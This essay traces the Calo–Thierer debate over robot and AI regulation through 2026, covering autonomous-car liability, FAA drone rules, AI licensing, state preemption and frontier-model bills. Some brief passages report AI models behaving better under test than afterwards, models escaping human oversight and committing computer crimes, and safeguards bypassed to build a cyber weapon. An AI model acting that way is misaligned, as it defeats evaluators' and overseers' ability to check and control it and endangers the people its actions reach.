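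Cruise also left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. Since June 2021 a federal order has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. Cruise agreed in 2024 to pay a $1.5 million penalty for its incomplete reports, and General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. The order does not require companies to get approval before launching a car, so it is compatible with most of what Thierer wanted. But it depends on officials who can tell when a company's account is incomplete, which was Calo's concern when he wrote about having to take Google's word for the safety of its cars.

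Product liability had its most important test so far in Benavides v. Tesla. Tesla's Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that needs constant supervision, so the car was not driverless, but Villasenor had expected design disputes where a car and its driver share responsibility. In April 2019 George McGee drove a Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles an hour while reaching for a phone he had dropped. He hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

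In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. The damages were $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supported" it (Jenkins, *US judge upholds $243 million verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in summer 2026.

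The verdict supports Villasenor's argument, since an ordinary jury divided the blame between a distracted driver and Tesla under existing law. But more than six years passed between the crash and the verdict, and the appeal could still overturn it. During those years neither Tesla nor its customers knew how much of the risk the company would bear.

Courts may also be less gentle than Thierer hoped. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) summarises a brief in which business groups argue that the verdict against Tesla would impose a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment, or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. That would reduce them to about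 $128 million. Calo had described product liability as a kind of regulation by the courts. A design duty that a jury imposes after the fact can cost a company as much as an agency's rule, and is harder to plan for.

The safety figures for driverless fleets are good. In 2025 Waymo, the largest American operator, published a comparison covering 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver through January of that year. It estimated that its cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same places, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Waymo's own researchers led the work, and the mileage was too small to support firm conclusions about deaths alone, since American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles.

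These numbers are evidence against the fear that permitting driverless cars early would make roads more dangerous. They are less useful for choosing between the two men's policies, because Waymo built its record under both light and strict rules. Its service was safe in Phoenix, where Arizona required little in advance, and still succeeded in San Francisco, where California required several permits.

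By 2025 Calo was defending an existing agency. The Tech Policy Lab's *Driverless vehicles need overarching, impartial regulation, Co-Director says* (2025) reports his comments to Politico that August about staff cuts at the Transportation Department. He called it "just stupid" to cut staff while the department was trying to revise its rules to accommodate autonomous vehicles. After a crash, he said, people need a "trusted expert body that's impartial", such as the department. This position is more modest than his 2014 one and harder for Thierer to oppose, because an agency needs people who understand its old rules even to remove them.

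### Drones

Congress told the FAA in 2012 to integrate drones into the national airspace, but businesses still needed special permission to fly them when Calo and Thierer wrote. The legal basis for this requirement was uncertain. In March 2014 an administrative law judge dismissed the FAA's fine against Raphael Pirker, who had filmed a university campus from a small drone, but the National Transportation Safety Board reversed the decision that November. Three days after Thierer's post, the FAA granted exemptions to six film and photography companies.

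The general rule came in 2016 and allowed commercial drones of up to 55 pounds to fly in daylight and within the operator's sight, with waivers for some other flights, according to AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026). Amendments in 2021 allowed certain flights over people, according to Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight*. These regulations gave drone operators more freedom because the previous default was a near-ban. Thierer's preference for fewer advance rules would have helped an aerial photographer in 2015 only if someone had first removed the existing restriction.

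Flights beyond the operator's sight, which deliveries and long inspections require, still depend on individual waivers. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* points out that after a disaster the area needing inspection may stretch for dozens of miles, while a pilot or a chain of observers has to keep the drone in view. The FAA has missed several deadlines for a general rule:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Congress's deadline for a proposed rule, which the FAA missed |
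| 7 August 2025 | The FAA published the proposal, known as Part 108 |
| 1 February 2026 | President Trump's deadline for the final rule, which the FAA missed |
| 10 July 2026 | White House review of the final rule began |
| 7 December 2026 | Congress's deadline for the final rule |

Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the review was still under way on 3 December, four days before the last deadline.

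Thierer would call this precaution, and for the early years he would largely be right. The FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations* describes a "phased, incremental approach", and the agency barred routine commercial flights until it had written rules for them. Calo argued that the FAA did not know what to say to Amazon about drone deliveries "and so it says 'no'". Both explanations can be true, since an agency that cannot judge a risk has a reason to forbid it.

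Neither fully explains the delay in 2026. The drone news site DroneXL (2026) attributes it to a dispute over who must give way, not to bureaucratic drift. The proposal would require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position electronically to yield to drones in some circumstances, with exceptions for aircraft using airports and heliports, busy controlled airspace, and flights over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened public comments on this question in January.

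The dispute is partly about who should pay. Private pilots could buy equipment that makes their aircraft visible to drones, or drone companies could fit sensors that detect aircraft without it. Engineers can estimate the cost and reliability of each option, but they cannot decide which group should pay. The Government Accountability Office gave Calo's case some support when it found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between crewed aircraft and drones. A robotics commission might have helped fill those gaps, but not settle the argument about fairness. The courts could not replace the rule either, since two pilots on a collision course need to know beforehand which of them must turn.

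### Robots in 2026

Congress has returned to the idea of a robotics commission, this time because of industrial competition. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *National Commission on Robotics Act* (2026) in the House on 3 February. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a Senate version on 4 June, and both bills went to committee. *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Establish National Commission on Robotics* (2026), from Senator Todd Young's office, describes an independent body that would evaluate American competitiveness and recommend policies. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Jay Obernolte at Robots Made in America*, Obernolte justified the bill by pointing to China's investment in robotics.

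Calo had also warned that other countries might overtake the United States, but he wanted a lasting body that would also advise on injuries, privacy and legal responsibility. The commission proposed in the bill would have a professional staff and the power to obtain information from any federal agency. It would have to give Congress an interim report within a year and a final report within two. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which supports the bill in *America Needs a National Robotics Strategy* (2026), compares the proposed commission to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Congress created that commission in the defence bill for the 2019 fiscal year, and it issued its final report and closed in 2021. It influenced policy without becoming a regulator, which is evidence against Thierer's prediction of regulatory creep, at least for advisory bodies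 with an end date. However, NHTSA and the FAA could not consult a temporary commission after it closed.

Neither Congress nor the White House had adopted a national robotics strategy when the foundation published its appeal in June. Other legislators focused more on who makes the robots. DLA Piper's *Congressional Robotics Caucus* describes the American Security Robotics Act, a bipartisan bill announced in March that would bar the federal government from buying or operating robots made by foreign entities.

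Thierer expects the states to act first. In the R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI*, published on 4 November 2026, he predicted that "a new class of robotics mandates will likely start to spread across the nation", alongside further state laws on AI software. He gave no example of such a mandate, and it is too early to check the forecast. He objected that a growing patchwork of state laws would be confusing and costly, especially for small companies. In 2014 Calo had called robot policy "hopelessly piecemeal", but his worry was that officials in one place would not learn from mistakes in another.

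## From a robotics commission to AI licensing and preemption, 2016 to 2026

In June 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public how the country should prepare for artificial intelligence. Thierer and Andrea Castillo, a colleague at Mercatus, replied with *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Calo had written about robots, but Thierer and Castillo discussed AI of every kind, including voice recognition and fraud detection. They recommended the light regulation they credited for the Internet's success, and cited a forecast that AI could be worth between $1.49 trillion and $2.95 trillion over ten years.

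Thierer and Castillo grouped Calo's commission with two newer proposals. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, had outlined an Artificial Intelligence Development Act, under which a federal agency would certify AI systems as safe. Andrew Tutt's "An FDA for Algorithms" had proposed an agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve new drugs before companies can sell them. Thierer and Castillo wrote that such proposals rest on precautionary reasoning, and repeated Thierer's strict definition of it, under which developers must prove an invention harmless.

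The definition fits Tutt, who wanted an agency that could keep some algorithms off the market until trials showed they were safe and effective. It does not fit Scherer very well, because Scherer's plan would have let companies sell uncertified systems. Those companies would have been liable for any harm without proof of fault, while makers of certified systems would have had limited liability. The plan was mostly product liability with an incentive to get certified, and Thierer generally favors product liability.

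It fits Calo least, because he had rejected a precautionary default and because a purely advisory body cannot make an inventor prove anything. Thierer and Castillo partly conceded this when they wrote that the proposed agencies would, "at a minimum", advise other officials. They may have assumed that advisers become regulators, as Thierer had predicted in 2014, but that prediction does not describe what Calo proposed.

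### The licensing debate of 2023

In May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on rules for AI. Several senators and witnesses, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, favoured pre-approval licensing, under which the government would have to clear a powerful model before its release. Mangu-Ward (2024), in *We Absolutely Do Not Need an FDA for AI*, recounts that speakers cited the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as examples to follow, and that Altman called the commission "a great analogy". Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley later released a framework that included a new agency, licences and greater liability for developers.

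Thierer and Neil Chilson, who now heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, answered in a piece for the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation. They repeated Thierer's 2014 warnings about regulatory capture and his comparison with computing, which never had its own regulator. They also pointed out that the federal government already had more than 430 departments, and that agencies such as NHTSA and the FDA could order dangerous products off the market.

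Thierer and Chilson made a new argument about expertise. Congress creates specialised agencies to gather knowledge it lacks, and Thierer and Chilson accepted that there may be "some advantage" in collecting AI's common core of technical knowledge in one place. But they argued that deciding whether a use of AI needs rules takes knowledge of policing, medicine or music, which existing agencies already have. In their view, an agency with power over every use would either duplicate the rest of government or become "a shadow legislator".

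This is a good objection to a regulator for all AI, but anyone who makes it concedes much of what Calo asked for in 2014, which was a small technical staff that other agencies could consult. The objection is also less convincing for the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier models. If one model can write music, give medical advice and break into computer networks, no existing agency is the obvious one to examine it.

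The warning about regulatory capture had become more persuasive, because a licence to release a frontier model could be worth billions and the head of a leading company was calling for licensing. Thierer and Chilson expected established firms to help write rules that smaller rivals and open-source developers could not afford to follow.

Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI* (2024) examined the comparison with drugs more carefully than either side had. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist and historian of the FDA, had co-edited the book on regulatory capture. He and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. The tests and the veto reinforce each other, since firms test more thoroughly when a sale depends on the results.

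The system works for drugs because of conditions that AI meets only in part:

- **A fixed product.** A drug is a particular molecule. Developers and customers can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools after approval, which may change its risks.
- **Known dangers.** Drug regulators know to look for liver damage and can estimate its frequency from large trials. Nobody has comparable statistics for catastrophic harm from AI, and a model may behave better during a test than afterwards.
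- **Harm only after release.** An unapproved drug can sit on a shelf fairly safely. Thieves could steal an unreleased model, so a regulator might have to control its development as well.
- **Visible firms.** This is where AI comes closest. Training a frontier model takes so much money and computing power that only a few companies can do it, and the owners of data centres may notice. Cheaper training or development abroad would weaken this advantage.

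Carpenter and Ezell say they have not proved licensing impossible. The FDA's system took decades to develop. A 1906 law let the government remove bad drugs from sale, review before sale began in the 1930s, and Congress required proof of effectiveness only in 1962. Lighter AI rules, such as reporting requirements, could similarly produce the knowledge that a licensing system would need. But they caution that under this gradual approach, the worst AI harms might occur before regulators had learned enough and be hard to reverse.

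Their history only partly supports Thierer's view that the government should learn before it imposes controls, because some of that learning came from regulation. They also note that approval rules often exist alongside lawsuits and self-regulation, so the usefulness of courts is not by itself a reason to reject licensing.

### The learning-period moratorium

State legislators moved faster than Congress. They introduced more than 900 AI bills in the first three months of 2025, compared with 743 in all of 2024. Thierer had proposed a "learning period moratorium" in May 2024, and he explained it again to a House working group. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) asked Congress to suspend certain new AI-specific rules at the federal, state and local levels for a limited time. Laws on matters such as fraud, civil rights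 and product recalls would still apply to AI.

He expected that small firms and open-source developers would have time to grow and that officials could find out which problems deserved rules. At a minimum, he wanted to stop states from regulating frontier models. California's legislature had tried to regulate them in 2024, but the governor vetoed its bill.

His precedents were a 1998 law against certain state and local taxes on Internet access and electronic commerce, and a 2004 law that limited federal regulation of commercial human spaceflight. Both measures were supposed to be temporary, but Congress made the tax law permanent in 2016, and the limit on spaceflight rules runs until 2028. If agencies tend to expand beyond their original limits, temporary bans on regulation may also last longer than planned.

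The House passed a ten-year moratorium in May 2025 as part of President Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It applied only to the states, so it was narrower than Thierer's proposal in one respect. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported it, while 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general objected. A five-year compromise failed. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had at first backed the idea, decided that Congress should pass protections for children and privacy before it stopped states from passing their own. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

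Trump then tried to restrain the states without a new statute. On 11 December he signed an order that lets the attorney general sue states over AI laws thought to be unconstitutional and attaches conditions to some federal funding, according to Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2025). Because a president cannot override a valid state law by order, Trump also called for legislation to do so, though with limits that an earlier draft had lacked (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

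### Overriding the states

Thierer had criticised central direction of technology for years, but he now wanted Congress to preempt, or override, state AI laws. In testimony to a House subcommittee in September 2025, he justified this on the grounds that the Constitution makes Congress responsible for commerce between states. Thierer (2025) argued that a company cannot easily build one model for California and another for Texas, so the strictest large state ends up setting the rules for everyone. On this view, preemption protects Texans from rules made by Californian legislators they cannot vote out.

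The position is more consistent than it first appears, because Thierer has always cared mainly about whether inventors need permission, and a state can require permission as easily as a federal agency can. He would also let states punish harmful uses of AI under their general laws and make rules for their own schools, police and elections.

In *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2025) made the federalist case against Thierer. They argued that states can act faster than Congress and are closer to the people affected, so states can try different rules and learn from the results. They dismissed complaints about a patchwork of laws because makers of cars, toys, food and drugs already cope with local regulation, and AI companies comply with stricter European rules. A moratorium might have prevented laws such as Tennessee's 2024 law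 against cloning musicians' voices.

Cars are a doubtful example, because federal law stops states from setting their own safety standards for vehicle features that a federal standard already covers. Thierer's testimony includes similar cases, such as aviation, railways and medical devices. But these cases also weaken the case for the 2025 moratorium. A federal agency regulates safety in each of those industries, so the public still had safety rules when Congress limited the states' powers. The House bill would have removed state AI laws without replacing them with federal ones, which was close to Blackburn's objection.

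Thierer partly answered this objection in his testimony by suggesting that Congress consider light federal rules at the same time, such as transparency requirements or tailored liability. He also argued that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence needed to judge frontier models. He wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, to oversee the safety of these models instead, and wrote that Congress could give NIST and CAISI "additional authority and funding" to do so. Apart from the point about classified intelligence, this closely resembles Calo's 2014 argument.

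### Permission without a new agency

The next proposal for an FDA for AI came from the Trump administration, which had promised to deregulate. In 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said that the White House was considering whether to make companies prove advanced models safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then pledged that Trump would continue to empower innovators, "not bureaucracy".

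In *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, published in Out of Control, Chilson and Thierer replied with the history of beta blockers, a class of heart drugs. The FDA approved propranolol three years after it became available in Europe, and took another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure. They cited estimates that delays to such drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. Officials get the blame when an approved drug kills someone, but rarely when patients die waiting for approval. They added that drugs take 10 to 15 years to develop, while AI models often last only 10 to 15 months. They also argued that requiring prior approval for a tool that produces speech may violate the First Amendment.

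The point about blame is sound and would apply to an AI regulator. But they counted only one kind of error and did not mention thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad while an FDA reviewer kept it off the American market. Drugs also differ from AI in that a bad drug mainly injures the people who take it, whereas a model that helps hackers can hurt people who have never used it.

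On 2 June Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order that opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation" and sets up a voluntary framework for developers to show the government their most advanced models before release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes a review of up to 30 days, focused on national security and especially a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing.

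Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to provide its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check the nationality of all its users, so it shut the models down for everyone. The government said a trusted partner had shown how to bypass a model's safeguards and make a cyber weapon, but Anthropic disputed the facts. Small Wars Journal (2026) calls this the first use of export controls against an AI model already in service, and adds that it is unsettled whether remote access to a model counts as an export. Public access to Fable 5 returned after 18 days.

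On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. In July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, explains that the group Protect Democracy is suing to obtain information about the framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that it is still unclear which models the framework covers.

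Adam Conner had already called the result "de facto licensing" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. He concedes that no single step amounts to a licensing system. But once the government had forced one company's models off the market, its requests to other companies were hard to refuse. First Amendment law generally requires a licensing system for speech to have clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and nobody outside the process can tell whether the framework has them.

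Thierer and Chilson opposed the withdrawal even though they disliked Anthropic's support for regulation. In comments reprinted in the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026), they warned that unexplained export controls would make companies delay new models. They also objected to hanging "a Sword of Damocles over every lab's head".

### Regulatory creep or missing expertise

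The events of June support Thierer's general fear of regulatory creep. Officials used a power over exports to decide whether Americans could use a commercial product. However, Thierer had predicted that advisers would turn into regulators, whereas the Commerce Department's export bureau had already been issuing and refusing licences for decades. He preferred relying on existing agencies and laws to creating new agencies. In this case, existing laws gave officials enough discretion to act without published criteria. A narrow new statute might have restricted them more.

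Calo's complaint about missing expertise also gets some support. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the shutdown on the lack of a trusted, standard process for evaluating models, which leaves the government with "blunt tools". But expertise alone would not have been enough, because the dispute was also about how much risk is acceptable and who decides. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare that Congress has to set the standards and the process.

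CAISI is the best available test of Thierer's prediction. The Commerce Department founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It develops standards and tests models by agreement with the companies that make them, so it is close to the advisory body Calo imagined, though for AI models rather than robots. After three years, it had not become a regulator. When the government wanted two models withdrawn in 2026, it used the export bureau's powers because CAISI had no power to order a withdrawal.

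CAISI, an advisory body, could gain regulatory power under the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill that two Democrats and a Republican in the House released in December 2026. The bill would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep humans in charge of AI research. If Congress passes it, an advisory body will have become a powerful regulator within a few years of its founding, as Thierer predicted. But the change would have come by public vote rather than by stealth, and Thierer himself had suggested giving CAISI more authority. Calo had openly allowed for an advisory body to become a regulator this way.

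### The bills of 2026 and Thierer's threshold

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI Act with two other serious bills on frontier models. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Thierer could therefore get the federal oversight he suggested without the preemption he wanted in return.

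| Bill | Who would test models | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Federal safety standards, power to block release, liability for models' unintended actions against outsiders |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval required before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |

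Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, a long time in AI. Meanwhile, the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, so the executive branch is still acting faster than Congress.

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill is much weaker than an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous models harder to block. The bill is evidence for Thierer's view that leading companies will try to write their own rules. But he expected them to seek heavy rules that would burden their rivals, and Hashim's complaint is that Anthropic wanted light ones.

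Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, pause advanced development indefinitely, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. In the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Thierer and Nicholas Thielman argued that the bill would damage growth, security and free speech, and would shrink the AI revenues that Sanders wanted to spend on public programmes. Thierer's description of his opponents as precautionary is accurate here, because a ban with a pause is precaution in the strict sense.

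In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview* of 2025, Thierer said there are "higher grounds" for precaution when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". Supporters of binding rules believe AI is dangerous enough to meet that standard. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups cited AI models that had escaped human oversight and committed computer crimes, and warned of catastrophic and "plausibly existential" risks.

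None of these risks clearly has all five of Thierer's features. The break-ins were tangible and immediate, but the damage reported so far has not been catastrophic. Human extinction would be catastrophic and irreversible, but experts disagree widely about its probability, and nobody can observe it in advance. If Thierer requires all five features, his test rules out the Sanders-Casar bill and probably the MONITOR Act's licences.

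But such a test would almost never allow precaution in time, because once a catastrophe is both highly probable and immediate, there may be little left to do about it. The test also requires each condition to be met separately, even though a small chance of an irreversible disaster can justify more caution than near-certain minor damage. Thierer may not intend the requirements to be so strict, since he accepts precaution for autonomous weapons, many of whose possible harms would be neither certain nor catastrophic.

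Thierer's principles are compatible with more of the SAFE AI Act than his hostility to regulation suggests. Its liability section would make developers pay after their models hurt someone, the kind of remedy he has preferred since 2014, although he might want narrower terms. The act would also give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. If officials used those powers only after finding a specific danger, the powers would resemble the recall powers that Thierer and Chilson cited in 2023 as a reason not to create a new agency.
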